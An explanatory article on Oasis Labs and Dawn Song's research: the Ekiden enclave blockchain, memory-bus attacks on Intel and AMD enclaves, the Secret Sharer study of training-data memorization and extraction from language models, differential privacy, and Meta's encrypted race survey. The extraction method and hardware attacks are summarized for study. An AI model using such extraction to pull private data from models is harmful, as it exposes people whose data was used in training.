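# Oasis Labs and Dawn Song's research on AI security and responsible AI

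## Dawn Song's Berkeley group and the founding of Oasis Labs

Oasis Labs is a San Francisco company that builds privacy technology. Dawn Song, a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, co-founded it in 2018 and was its chief executive when it came out of stealth that summer. Song specializes in computer security, and much of her research is on the security of AI. She studies how an attacker can make a machine learning model fail and how a trained model can reveal its training data.

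Song is involved in both Oasis Labs and the AI research, and both deal with privacy, but neither fact shows that the company used the research. Stronger evidence would be a laboratory design that appears in a product, or a statement by the company that it built on a particular piece of work. The best candidate is Ekiden, a system for running programs on secret data, which Song and eight co-authors described in 2018.

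Song earned her first degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing and her doctorate at Berkeley in 2002. She taught at Carnegie Mellon University for five years, joined the Berkeley faculty in 2007 and won a MacArthur Fellowship in 2010. She first became known for her work on the security of ordinary software. Her 2005 paper on dynamic taint analysis, which follows suspect data through a program as it runs, is among the classics of the field, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (*计算机安全第一人宋晓冬，加入Meta*, June 2026).

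Before Oasis Labs, Song and her student Noah Johnson founded Ensighta Security, which the security firm FireEye later bought. Traders Union's *Dawn Song Biography, Career, Net Worth, and Key Insight* also records the sale. Johnson co-founded Oasis Labs as well.

### The founders and the launch

Seedtable's directory entry *Dawn Song* lists four founders: Song, Johnson, Raymond Cheng as chief technology officer and Bobby Jaros as chief operating officer. Cheng was a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley, and Johnson gave Berkeley as an affiliation on the Ekiden paper. Jaros is the only founder who did not co-author that paper.

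Oasis Labs launched publicly on July 9, 2018, with $45 million from more than 70 investors. SiliconANGLE's *Blockchain startup Oasis Labs raises $45M for ‘privacy-first’ cloud* (2018) lists the venture firm Accel and Andreessen Horowitz's new cryptocurrency fund as the biggest names among them. Song promised a platform that would give people control over their data without the slowness and lack of privacy of existing blockchains. A spokesperson said the company meant to compete with both Amazon's cloud business and Ethereum, the leading blockchain for running programs. Developers would be able to join by invitation from August.

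The company gave little detail on how any of this would work, but it said the platform incorporated open-source technology from the founders' academic research, and it named two projects. Elastic Sensitivity is a tool for answering database queries under differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what a computation reveals. Song and Johnson are both authors of the paper behind it. Keystone is an effort to build open-source secure hardware. A notice for a technical event that Oasis Labs held in May 2018 also linked to the Ekiden paper. The company therefore credited Berkeley research on privacy and hardware from its first public day, but not Song's work on attacking AI models.

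Oasis Labs is separate from the Oasis Network and the Oasis Foundation, so readers can't draw firm conclusions about the company from news about either. The Oasis Network is a public blockchain. The Oasis Foundation, also called the Oasis Protocol Foundation, supports that blockchain and funds work on it. Blockworks' *Oasis Foundation Launches $160M Fund for DeFi, NFTs, Metaverse and More* describes one such programme, a fund for people building applications on the Network.

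### How Ekiden works

A blockchain is a record that many computers keep jointly, under rules that stop any one of them from rewriting it. A smart contract is a program that those computers run, so that no single party can alter it or its record. On Ethereum, every participating computer checks each contract's work by repeating it. The data must therefore be public, and the whole network runs only about as fast as one machine. This limited capacity makes computation expensive. *Ekiden* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) reports that in August 2017, adding two numbers together a million times in an Ethereum contract cost $26.55, roughly a hundred million times the price on Amazon's cloud.

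Their remedy was the trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, a protected area of a processor that is supposed to hide its contents from everyone, including the machine's owner. The processor encrypts any data that moves from the enclave to main memory. It can also issue an attestation, a digital signature showing that a particular program ran inside a genuine enclave and produced a particular result. Ekiden used Intel's version, Software Guard Extensions (SGX).

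Enclaves and blockchains have opposite weaknesses. An enclave can keep a secret, but its host can switch it off at any moment and it has no dependable storage of its own. A blockchain stays available and remembers everything, in public. Ekiden splits the work accordingly. "Compute nodes" with enclaves run the contracts, and "consensus nodes", which need no special hardware, maintain the blockchain. A contract is a function that takes an old state and an input and returns an output and a new state:

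(output, new state) = Contract(old state, input)

One request then goes as follows.

1. The user fetches the contract's public key from the blockchain, encrypts the input with it and sends the result to a compute node.
2. The compute node fetches the contract's code and its encrypted old state from the blockchain and loads everything into an enclave.
3. The enclave gets the decryption keys from a committee of key-managing nodes, runs the program and encrypts the new state. The hardware signs an attestation, which Intel's attestation service confirms.
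4. The enclave sends the user the output, still encrypted. Once the user acknowledges it, the new state goes to the consensus nodes with the attestation and a hash (a short fingerprint) of the old state.
5. The consensus nodes check the signature and compare the hash with the latest state on the chain. If the two match, they store the new encrypted state. If not, they reject the update.
6. Only after the chain has accepted the new state does the enclave release the key to the output.

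The last two steps deal with a problem that arises only when the two technologies are combined. An enclave has no trustworthy clock, so a dishonest host can feed it an old state without being detected. The host could then rerun a random draw until it got the result it wanted, or keep resetting a counter that limits the number of queries on a private dataset. Ekiden relies on the chain to reject any update that starts from a stale state. The output stays locked until the chain accepts the update, so the host gains nothing by reverting to an old state.

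The key committee limits the damage from a broken enclave. Each member holds a share of a contract's long-term key, and the members never assemble the full key. They use their shares to derive new short-lived keys each period, and they cap the number any compute node can request. An attacker who breaks into one compute node should therefore get only recent data from some contracts.

### What the prototype did

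The team built Ekiden in about 7,500 lines of Rust and wrote or adapted several contracts for it. They used one, a machine learning framework, to train a credit-scoring model and a heart disease predictor on standard research datasets, adding differential-privacy noise during training. Another learned to predict temperatures from sensor readings that arrived every 20 seconds from buildings in Berkeley. The contracts also included a poker game that could continue after a player left and a copy of the secret breeding program from CryptoKitties, an Ethereum game about virtual cats.

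The headline figures are 600 times the throughput of Ethereum, 400 times less latency and 1,000 times less cost. They come from one simple token-transfer contract, run on a small set-up of four consensus nodes on Amazon's cloud and a single compute node with 8 GB of memory. Cheng and colleagues took the Ethereum figures from public statistics for March 2018, and they say that part of the speed came from the faster blockchain under their prototype. When they added artificial delays to that blockchain to test this, throughput held up well. They made no comparison for the machine learning contracts because Ethereum had nothing comparable to run. The figures are good evidence that moving computation off the chain improves performance and lowers cost, but much weaker evidence of how a large public network would perform.

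### The author list

Five of the paper's nine authors (Cheng, Johnson, Song, Warren He and Nicholas Hynes) list both UC Berkeley and Oasis Labs as affiliations. A sixth, Jernej Kos, lists only Oasis Labs. The other three worked at Cornell Tech and the University of Illinois. The acknowledgments thank Intel and cite grants from the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

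The connection between Song's Berkeley group and Oasis Labs went well beyond Song herself. At least by the time of the Ekiden paper's extended version, two thirds of the people behind Ekiden belonged to the company, so for this project the laboratory and the company were largely the same people. Seedtable even gives Ekiden (misspelled) as the name of the company's platform. The affiliations show that the university and the company worked on Ekiden together, rather than the company adopting a finished university invention.

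In an interview, Oasis' *Architecting a Confidential Web3*, Kos recalls meeting Song through a tool for building web applications without code. Their collaboration led him to deep learning, and to work on adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong) and on extracting data from AI models. He then worked on Ekiden, which he calls a starting point "in a way" for the Oasis Network. He became director of the Oasis Foundation and technical lead for the Network's core software. Kos therefore brought experience of Song's AI research to Oasis, but he describes taking only Ekiden into the Network's design.

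### The trouble with enclaves

The main objection to this approach is that enclaves leak. Cheng and colleagues acknowledged that SGX was open to side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from traces such as timing or patterns of memory use, and wrote that Ekiden "largely defers protections to the application developer." Their security argument allows for an attacker reading the contents of a small fraction of enclaves, but otherwise assumes that the hardware works.

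Berkeley researchers soon tested that kind of assumption. In 2020, Lee, Jung and colleagues eavesdropped on the wires between processor and memory in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*. The contents were encrypted but the addresses were not, so an attacker could see which locations a program was reading and in what pattern.

The attacks of autumn 2025 went further and got much cheaper. Each uses an interposer, a small device that sits between a memory module and its slot:

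- Battering RAM makes two memory addresses lead to the same physical location. KU Leuven, whose researchers developed it with the University of Birmingham, puts the cost of the device at under 50 euros.
- WireTap, which its discoverers disclosed on September 30, needed under $1,000 of hardware and 45 minutes to obtain a key for forging SGX attestations. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the attackers used a forged attestation to join the test version of Secret Network, a blockchain for private contracts, and received its master secret.
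- TEE.fail extended the method in October to the newest server processors from Intel and AMD.

WireTap and TEE.fail exploit a shortcut in how server chips encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so attackers can build a dictionary of ciphertexts and look up the ones they observe. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) recovered an Intel attestation key after observing a single signing operation. For a design like Ekiden, this is worse than a side channel, because whoever holds a stolen key can forge results as well as read secrets. Ekiden's consensus nodes accept any new state that follows from the latest one and has a valid signature.

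Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) treats physical attacks of this sort as out of scope. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the security writer Schneier (2025) objects that physical access is exactly what enclaves are meant to protect against. Each position makes sense for a different kind of buyer. A bank that rents servers can rely on the guards at the data centre. Many blockchains let anyone join from anywhere, and Chuang and colleagues point out that they adopted enclaves to avoid trusting whoever runs the machine.

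Oasis responded to the Battering RAM and WireTap attacks in a post titled *Oasis Unaffected by TEE Vulnerabilities*. The Network's key managers and its main confidential platform, Sapphire, run on the first version of SGX, which encrypts memory differently. Key managers need governance approval, and operators of confidential contracts must put up at least five million of the Network's ROSE tokens. Encryption keys also rotate each period, much as in the Ekiden design.

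*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026), an independent study, confirms the hardware claim. The older consumer version of SGX resisted this class of attack because its encryption varied with every write. But Intel has discontinued that version, partly because it was slow. Sakurai sees no realistic prospect of a robust hardware fix as of 2026, so the Network's best protection has no successor. The entry rules keep strangers out, but they do little against an approved operator who opens up his own machine. They are also stricter than Ekiden's proposal, which would have let anyone with a suitable processor run contracts.

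### Oasis Labs and Song in 2026

The dated evidence about the company itself ends early. Welcome to the Jungle's *Oasis Labs*, an undated profile, describes a product named Parcel, a kit for developers who handle sensitive data. Locke (2022), in *Equifax and Oasis partnering to build ‘privacy first’ on-chain KYC solution*, reported that in October 2022 the company announced a partnership with the credit bureau Equifax to build identity checks for blockchain services. According to Locke, Song spoke for Oasis Labs and called the deal a "first step" towards an identity check that would work across different blockchains. The partnership was a curious one because the Ekiden paper had argued for decentralized credit scoring by citing the dangers of a few large credit bureaus, with the 2017 data breach at Equifax as its example.

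More recent Oasis news concerns the Foundation. In an undated post, *Oasis: New Chapter*, Oasis announced a shift from infrastructure to its own applications, starting with Privana Finance, a private trading service. The post describes the service as live, but CommunityOne's *Privana Private DeFi Launch on Oasis*, also undated, offers only a waiting list. Neither source shows that Oasis Labs is still in business.

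Song co-founded the AI security company Virtue AI in 2024. In June 2026, Chow (2026), in *Meta’s new AI research chief says agents are next big real-world milestone*, described her as Meta's new vice president of AI research. She may not have held that post for long, because Meta said in October that it was letting go of the employees it had hired from Virtue AI, according to Gold (2026), in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*. CryptoSlate's *Dawn Song* still lists her as chief executive of Oasis Labs, but the profile is undated. 机器之心 called her the company's founder in June 2026 and mentioned no current post there, so it is unclear whether she still has one.

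## The Secret Sharer and differential privacy

An enclave of the kind Ekiden uses keeps data hidden while a program processes it. But if the program trains a machine learning model, people outside the enclave will eventually query that model, and its outputs may reveal the data that the hardware protected. In February 2018, five months before Oasis Labs launched, Song and four co-authors posted *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018), which examined how much a text-generating model reveals about rare items in its training data and how a developer could find this out before releasing the model.

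"The Secret Sharer" examines unintended memorization, in which a model retains rare training data that does not help it perform its task. For example, a program that completes people's sentences needs to learn common phrases, but not one person's credit card number.

### Canaries and exposure

To measure memorization, the team planted random sequences, called canaries, in the training text. A typical canary was the phrase "The random number is" followed by nine random digits. After training, they compared the probability the model gave the planted number with the probabilities it gave all the other numbers that could have filled the same slot. A high probability alone would not show memorization, because any decent language model gives ordinary phrases a high probability, even if they never appeared in its training data.

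Sorting the candidates from most to least likely gives the planted canary a rank, and the rank gives its exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of possible canaries) − log₂(rank of the planted canary)

Nine digits allow a billion canaries, and log₂ of a billion is about 30. A canary at rank 1 therefore has an exposure of about 30 bits, and someone with access to the model would guess it first. At rank 1,000 the exposure is about 20 bits, and halfway down the list, where the model gives a guesser no advantage, it is 1 bit. In one test the planted number ranked first. The second-ranked number differed from it by a single digit and was about a fifteenth as probable.

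Scoring a billion candidates takes a long time, so the team usually scored a sample and fitted a curve to the results. The resulting estimate can exceed 30 bits when the canary scores much better than the other candidates.

To test whether memorized secrets could be extracted, the team wrote a search that builds a number digit by digit and always extends the most promising partial number first. It found a fully memorized nine-digit canary in about 100,000 queries instead of a billion. In a set of tests with canaries of about this size, the search always succeeded when the estimated exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31, which makes high exposure a useful warning that a secret can be extracted.

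### What the models memorized

The simplest experiment used about 5 MB of financial news text from the Penn Treebank. Carlini and colleagues added one sentence containing a social security number and trained a small model to predict the next character. Given the sentence's opening words and the first two to four characters of the number, the model produced the rest. It had memorized the number even though its roughly 600,000 parameters were too few to store the whole text.

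A planted secret might be a special case, so the team also looked for real ones. The Enron emails, which US regulators released during their investigation of the company, contain credit card and social security numbers that employees had sent each other. The team trained a separate model on the mail of each user who had sent at least one such secret. Of the ten secrets they list, the search recovered two credit card numbers and one social security number.

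Translation models had the same weakness. The team added a canary, in both languages, to a dataset of 100,000 English-Vietnamese sentence pairs. When the canary was inserted once, the model assigned it about a thousand times the probability expected by chance, and when it was inserted four times, the model memorized it completely.

The largest test, on Google's Smart Compose, had a more reassuring result. Smart Compose suggests endings for sentences in emails, and Google trained it on the messages of millions of users. The team inserted canaries of five or seven random words, each between one and 10,000 times, into a training set of over a billion sequences. Even 10,000 insertions produced an exposure of only 10, far too low for extraction, and the model showed no measurable memorization of the rarest canaries. The volume of data helped, because the model trained on each canary much less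 often than a small model that passes over its text many times.

"The Secret Sharer" reports that Google based tests for Smart Compose on the exposure measure. Two of the paper's co-authors, Carlini and Úlfar Erlingsson, worked at Google Brain.

The extraction attack assumed that the attacker knew the words around the secret and could see the model's probabilities, which most products hide. The models were recurrent networks, an older design, and the exposure figures do not carry over to current chatbots. Carlini, Song and others extended the attack in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), which recovered training text from GPT-2, a much larger model that OpenAI had trained on web pages.

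### Why ordinary safeguards failed

Carlini and colleagues found that early stopping does not prevent memorization. Early stopping means ending training when a model performs best on fresh text, and it is the usual remedy for overtraining, in which a model keeps improving on its training data but gets worse on everything else. In a run on a small part of the Penn Treebank, exposure peaked at the tenth pass through the data, exactly when the model performed best on fresh text, so early stopping would have saved the model when exposure was highest.

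Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, made no significant difference at settings that preserved accuracy. Penalizing large parameters made no significant difference either. Storing each parameter in 8 bits instead of 32 left the canary extractable. Filtering secrets out of the text before training is sensible, but a filter misses formats that its author did not foresee.

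Training settings did affect memorization. Two versions of a stronger word-level model reached nearly the same accuracy, yet one memorized its canary far more than the other. A developer who measures exposure can pick the safer version while losing little accuracy.

The one defense that worked throughout was differential privacy. A randomized procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible results,

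Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, so an observer learns very little about whether a given record was included. At ε = 4 the factor is about 55, which is a much weaker guarantee. To train a model this way, a developer caps each example's influence on each update and adds enough random noise to mask any single example.

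The protection reduces accuracy. The results below are for the small Penn Treebank model with one planted canary. A lower loss means better predictions.

| Training | ε | Test loss | Estimated exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no guarantee | 1.17 | 31.0 |
| Differentially private | 1,000,000,000 | 1.26 | 2.8 |
| Differentially private | 5.26 | 1.41 | 1.8 |
| Differentially private | 0.65 | 1.69 | 1.1 |

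Strong protection raised the loss by 44%, and the team's private training ran 10 to 100 times slower than ordinary training. The second row is surprising because an ε of a billion guarantees nothing, yet a trace of noise and a cap on each example's influence were enough to stop the extraction. Such light protection may not stop other attacks, since low exposure shows only that one method of guessing fails. A small ε also covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

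### From Uber's queries to PrivateSQL

Johnson and Song were applying differential privacy to databases before the memorization study appeared. With Joseph Near, also then at Berkeley, they examined 8.1 million queries that Uber employees wrote between 2013 and 2016 in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. *Towards Practical Differential Privacy for SQL Queries* (Johnson, Near and Song, 2017) reported that 62% of the queries used a join, which combines tables by matching their entries. Earlier privacy tools either handled joins poorly or required changes to the database.

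Joins are hard because of sensitivity, the most that one record can change an answer. Adding one person to a simple headcount changes it by one, so a little noise hides that person. But if an analyst joins a table of drivers to a table of trips and counts the matches, removing a driver with 5,000 trips changes the count by 5,000, and across all conceivable databases this change has no upper limit. An alternative is to measure how much a single record could change the answer in the actual database, but calculating this directly at Uber would have required more than a billion extra queries for each original one.

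The team's solution, elastic sensitivity, is an upper bound on the effect of one record. The system calculates it from the text of the query and from counts, recorded in advance, of how often the values used for matching occur in each table. The team proved that the bound is never too low. Their system, FLEX, worked with existing databases and added 0.03% to running time. It introduced only small errors for most of the 9,862 real statistical queries the team tried. However, only about a third of Uber's queries were purely statistical. The rest returned raw data, which differential privacy is not designed to protect.

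Chorus, the successor, rewrites an analyst's query so that the database adds the noise while computing the answer. Johnson, Near and colleagues reported in *CHORUS* (2018) that Uber had deployed it and that it handled more than 10,000 queries a day. Uber archived its public version of the code in December 2019, and by 2021 the company said it no longer used Chorus, according to Boenisch, Munz and colleagues in *Side-channel attacks on query-based data anonymization*.

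Oasis Labs sells PrivateSQL, which works in much the same way. It intercepts SQL queries, rewrites them with differential privacy and returns the protected answers, according to Oasis Labs' *The Future of Responsible AI*. It supports several common databases, and administrators can adjust the privacy settings. PrivateSQL is available on Google's cloud marketplace, according to *Launching PrivateSQL*, an undated announcement on the company's home page.

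There is strong evidence that this research carried over into Oasis Labs' products. At its launch, the company named Elastic Sensitivity among the academic technologies in its platform, and Johnson, a co-founder, was the lead author of both database papers. Vishwanath Raman, the company's privacy architect, later appeared on the podcast Zero Knowledge, and the episode notes list both papers among the works discussed. The product page does not mention Chorus, and other systems also rewrite queries, so the link between Chorus and PrivateSQL is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

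According to the product page, it is also impossible to identify an individual from query results, however complex the query. Differential privacy does not guarantee this, because the strength of its protection depends on the ε that the administrator chooses.

Software that implements differential privacy can also leak data. Boenisch and colleagues built a working tool from Uber's archived Chorus code and reconstructed millions of data values exactly, with a total ε below 1. The noise worked as intended, but the database's timing and error messages revealed the values. One author had co-founded Aircloak, which sold a rival product, but the team reported attacks on that product too. The results do not necessarily apply to Uber's own installation, which may have differed. The underlying weakness can in principle affect any privacy layer placed in front of a standard database, including PrivateSQL.

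### The privacy budget

Differential privacy limits what one answer reveals, but the privacy losses from several answers add up. If an analyst asks ten questions at ε = 0.1 each, the total is ε = 1. Garrido, Liu and colleagues (2023) explain in *Lessons Learned* that an attacker who repeats a question can average away the noise, because it centers on zero.

A headcount at ε = 0.1 with the standard form of noise is typically off by about 14. Averaging 10,000 such answers reduces the typical error to about 0.14, which reveals the exact count. A safe system therefore keeps a running total, the privacy budget, and stops answering once the total reaches a limit. Uber's public Chorus code contained no such counter, so anyone who used it had to write one.

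A company that runs its own database can keep the counter on its own server, but an enclave on a stranger's machine is open to the rewinding attack that Ekiden guards against, in which the host restarts the enclave from an old copy and the counter goes back to its old value. Cheng and colleagues also describe a variant in which the host shows the enclave a forged blockchain so that old data looks current. The budget must therefore be recorded somewhere the host doesn't control, which in Ekiden is the blockchain. On a chain with a known set of operators, signatures from enough of them prove to the enclave that the record is genuine.

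Oasis Labs combined differential privacy with a ledger in a pilot with the carmaker BMW. Liu reported in *Oasis Labs Partners With BMW Group To Build The Next Generation* that BMW's teams and outside partners would be able to use the company's data under differential privacy, and that the ledger could permanently record every access. A permanent log is well suited to tracking a privacy budget, but a system must also add up the privacy losses and refuse queries that would exceed the budget.

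Song has also worked with BMW as an academic, co-authoring *Lessons Learned* with lead author Gonzalo Garrido, who was affiliated with BMW Group. The team interviewed 24 practitioners at nine companies that had not deployed differential privacy. Analysts complained of long waits for access to sensitive data, and SQL mattered more to their work than machine learning did. This suggests there was a market for something like PrivateSQL, but BMW's connection to both the pilot and the study does not show that the pilot informed the study.

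### Private training on pooled data

Hospitals might want to train a model on their combined records without showing those records to one another. An enclave can receive each hospital's encrypted data and train the model without exposing the records to the machine's owner. This solves only part of the problem, because anyone who then gets the model can query it as often as they like, and *The Secret Sharer* showed that queries can reveal training data.

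*Efficient Deep Learning on Multi-Source Private Data* (Hynes, Cheng and Song, 2018) presents Myelin, a system that three of the Ekiden researchers described in July 2018, the month Oasis Labs launched. Myelin addresses both halves of the problem by training a model inside an enclave and making the training differentially private. Before sending any data, each provider checks the enclave's attestation, which shows what program is running. The enclave then requests a fixed-size chunk from every provider at each step, so that the traffic reveals nothing about the contents. Myelin also replaces operations whose timing or memory use would depend on the data.

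Hynes and colleagues tested Myelin on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images, with ε = 4. One network's accuracy fell from 89.5% to 84.4%, and a deeper network's fell from 92.4% to 90.8%. Training took 9% and 5% longer, respectively, than ordinary training on the same processor. The slowdown was much smaller than in *The Secret Sharer*, partly because Myelin combines the steps that cap each example's influence and add noise to it. However, the tasks were different, and the baseline ran on an ordinary processor rather than the much faster graphics chips most developers use.

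The guarantee is fairly loose at an ε of 4, and it depends on the security of Intel's hardware. However, the buyer of a finished model can query it without limit, because the privacy loss occurs during training and queries don't add to it. Myelin would therefore need a counter only for repeated training on the same data, whereas a SQL service has to count every query.

The authors planned to build Myelin into a marketplace for private data. *A Demonstration of Sterling* (Hynes, Dao and colleagues, 2018) showed such a marketplace, which used smart contracts and enclaves to train models on people's health data and check the models' privacy properties.

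Myelin is also the closest documented link between *The Secret Sharer* and Oasis Labs. The Myelin paper cites the study to support the point that protecting data also means protecting the model's parameters. Cheng, a co-author of the Myelin paper, was Oasis Labs' technology chief, so the company's leadership knew of the result by the time it launched. But the paper lists only Berkeley affiliations for its three authors and presents Myelin as research, not a company product.

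Jernej Kos is another link. He co-wrote *The Secret Sharer*, listing the National University of Singapore as his affiliation, and Ekiden, listing Oasis Labs. So someone at the company knew the memorization research well, but that does not establish that the company used it. PrivateSQL is no evidence either way, because it protects the answers to database queries, not trained models.

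## The Meta fairness survey and the Berkeley RDI center

Oasis Labs worked more directly on AI models in a project for Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Meta wanted to know whether its AI systems served people of different races equally well, but it did not collect data on its users' race. In July 2022 it began inviting American Instagram users to state their race in a survey designed so that Meta could not see individual answers. Oasis Labs helped design the cryptography and held part of the data.

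In 2018, Facebook agreed to an audit of its civil rights record. The 2020 audit report found that the company had repeatedly failed to address hatred and bigotry on its platform, according to Axios' *Meta to study race of Instagram users*. The company then hired Roy Austin to set up a civil rights team. Austin (2021), in *Race Data Measurement and Meta’s Commitment to Fair and Inclusive Products*, proposed filling the gap in Meta's data on users' race by estimating race from surnames and ZIP codes and by running a voluntary survey. The survey would use secure multi-party computation (MPC), which lets several parties compute a joint result without seeing one another's inputs.

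### How MPC adds up secret answers

Suppose a survey answer is 1 if a person ticked a particular box and 0 if she did not. A computer can split the answer 1 into three shares, 37, 58 and 7, and give each to a different holder. The shares add up to 102, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 101. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 101. Someone with only the first two shares learns nothing about the answer, because a third share of 7 would make it 1, a third share of 6 would make it 0, and both are equally likely.

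A second person answers 0, which the computer splits into 20, 90 and 92. Each holder adds its two shares, again modulo 101. The results are 57, 47 and 99, which total 203 and leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 101, so one of the two people ticked the box, but no holder knows which.

A fairness test also requires information about how a model treated each person. If the model gave the first person a score of 3 and the second a 5, each holder multiplies its shares by those scores before adding them. The results are 9, 18 and 77, which total 104 and leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 101. That remainder is the combined score of everyone who ticked the box. Dividing it by the number of people who ticked the box gives the group's average, which an analyst can compare with other groups' averages.

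### From the survey to a single number

Meta's *Assessing fairness of our products while protecting people’s privacy* (2022) describes the real procedure:

1. A notice in the Instagram feed took volunteers to a one-question survey run by the polling firm YouGov. Each volunteer got a new random identifier. YouGov saw the answer and the identifier but not the account, while Meta could match the identifier to the account but did not see the answer.
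2. YouGov split the answers into shares and sent them to Northeastern University, Texas Southern University, the University of Central Florida and Oasis Labs. It was to delete the original answers within 30 days.
3. Meta calculated a score for every respondent, such as the output of one of its models. It encrypted the scores and sent them to the four holders, labelled with the random identifiers.
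4. The holders combined the encrypted scores with their shares, added noise for differential privacy and returned an encrypted result.
5. Meta decrypted one number, the total score for the chosen group plus the noise.

Oasis Labs' *Privacy-Preserving AI* also lists homomorphic encryption and zero-knowledge range proofs among the system's components. Homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them, so the holders could use Meta's scores without seeing them. A range proof shows that an encrypted number lies within agreed limits without revealing the number. It was probably meant to stop Meta from cheating. If Meta gave one person a score of a million and everyone else zero, the total would reveal that person's answer, because noise meant to hide ordinary scores would be far too small.

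The technical paper behind the project, *How Meta is working to assess fairness in relation to race* (Alao, Bogen and colleagues, 2021), came out eight months before the survey. It described methods that Meta was still "scoping and piloting", and Meta later cited it as documentation for its use of MPC.

YouGov had the original answers for up to 30 days, so Meta (2023) overstated the protection when it said the method guaranteed that no party could access individual responses. If YouGov had passed the answers to Meta, Meta could have matched them to accounts. The protection was much better after YouGov deleted its copy, because all four holders would have had to pool their shares to recover the answers, and even then they would have had only random identifiers. The published descriptions mention no enclaves, so the system apparently avoided the hardware weaknesses that affect designs like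 Ekiden.

### Who built it

Oasis Labs says that it "designed and built" the system in partnership with Meta. Austin's July 2022 update says only that the company "helped develop the approach". Meta's own announcement, however, quotes Song as saying that Oasis Labs "co-designed and built" the system. It also quotes Abhi Shelat, a computer scientist at Northeastern, as saying that his side devised a new protocol with Oasis and Meta.

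These accounts are compatible. The design was joint, and Oasis Labs did at least a substantial part of the building. Meta published Song's version alongside its own, which suggests that it did not object. The 2021 technical paper lists five authors, and Song is not one of them.

The project used academic cryptography, but there is no sign that it came from Song's laboratory. MPC dates from the 1970s and 1980s, and neither company credits a Berkeley paper. The named academic contributor to the protocol was at Northeastern.

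### What the survey achieved

Meta's January 2023 progress report describes the survey but gives no response rate or findings about any model. No results appear to have been published since. Meta later broke up the Responsible AI team that had worked on the survey and moved most of its staff to generative AI, according to The Decoder's *Meta splits Responsible AI team between generative AI and AI infrastructure*. Axios (2025) reported that Austin left in January 2025, the same week Mark Zuckerberg moved the company sharply to the right.

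Encryption could not correct for self-selection in the survey. Instagram (2022) invited a random selection of users, but those who accepted may have differed from those who ignored the notice. LinkedIn has had the same problem with its voluntary questionnaire, which covers about 6% of its American members. Osoba, He and colleagues (2026) tried to correct for it statistically in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*. Their corrected figures gave the right direction of bias but not a reliable estimate of its size.

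Measurement alone also does not correct anything. Meta's system for housing ads, by contrast, compares the audience that sees an ad with the audience eligible to see it and automatically reduces large differences. That system relies on estimates of race, not on the survey. Guidehouse, a firm that checked Meta's compliance after a federal lawsuit, verified how Meta applied the estimates.

The estimates come from Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines census figures on surnames and places:

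Pr(race | surname, place) ∝ Pr(race | surname) × Pr(place | race)

*Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues, 2024) gives an invented example in which a person named Diaz in ZIP code 90403 has an 81% chance of being Hispanic and a 13% chance of being white. Estimating race from surname and ZIP code in this way is reportedly less accurate for younger people. It also assumes that surname and location are unrelated within a racial group, which is often false. A survey avoids both problems by asking people directly, which was a good reason to attempt one.

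Civil rights groups had for years wanted companies to measure bias. In *Meta’s Racial Identification Data Survey Holds Promise* (2022), Maya Wiley, head of The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a large coalition of such groups, welcomed the plan and called good data essential. Without such data, a company cannot find a racial disparity in its models or show that it has fixed one. Measurement is also becoming a legal duty in the European Union. Baranowska, Eguíluz Castañeira and colleagues (2026) note that the AI Act requires fairness monitoring of high-risk hiring systems after their release, and they consider MPC a promising way to do it without exposing sensitive data.

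LinkedIn now uses a different design on its ranking systems. It combines surname estimates with members' voluntary answers, and two teams inside the company compute the result on encrypted data. LinkedIn randomizes the voluntary answers at the start, whereas Meta's partners added noise to the total at the end. With six racial categories, the randomization leaves a true answer unchanged with probability e^ε / (e^ε + 5), or about 60% when ε is 2. Osoba and colleagues consider LinkedIn's guarantee stronger because it protects each answer before any computation. But both teams work for LinkedIn, so a user who distrusts the company has more reason to prefer Meta's arrangement, in which outsiders held the shares.

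### The "responsible data economy" and Berkeley RDI

In *Taking Responsibility for Data*, an essay on her hopes for 2020, Song called for a "responsible data economy" in which people and businesses would control the data they own. Secure hardware and cryptography would protect data during computation, and a distributed ledger would make its use auditable. She also wanted progress in differential privacy and in federated learning, which trains a shared model without gathering everyone's data in one place. She signed the essay as chief executive of Oasis Labs and wrote that the company was building parts of this vision.

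In *Building towards a responsible data economy*, Song (2021) presented the same programme at a Microsoft research conference, this time as a Berkeley professor. She added that people should get a fair share of the value created from data. She had therefore presented the programme in both her business and academic roles before Berkeley had a center with a similar aim.

The Berkeley Center for Responsible, Decentralized Intelligence (RDI) was operating by February 2022, when the Algorand Foundation (2022), which supports the Algorand blockchain, announced funding for it. The center's deputy director called it "new" at the time. According to Berkeley RDI's *Summit on Decentralization & AI*, a 2025 presentation for possible sponsors, Song and the finance scholar Christine Parlour direct the center, and 18 faculty members from across the university take part.

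The center's stated aim is a "responsible digital economy", which is close to Song's phrase for Oasis Labs. Her data economy focuses on who controls personal data and who profits from it, while the center's mission is to advance decentralization, meaning systems that no single organization controls. The center's early work was mainly about blockchains and finance.

The only known connections between the center and Oasis Labs, the Oasis Foundation or the Oasis Network are Song and a similar vocabulary. No formal or financial tie is known, though a complete list of the center's donors could still show one.

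### From blockchain courses to AI agents

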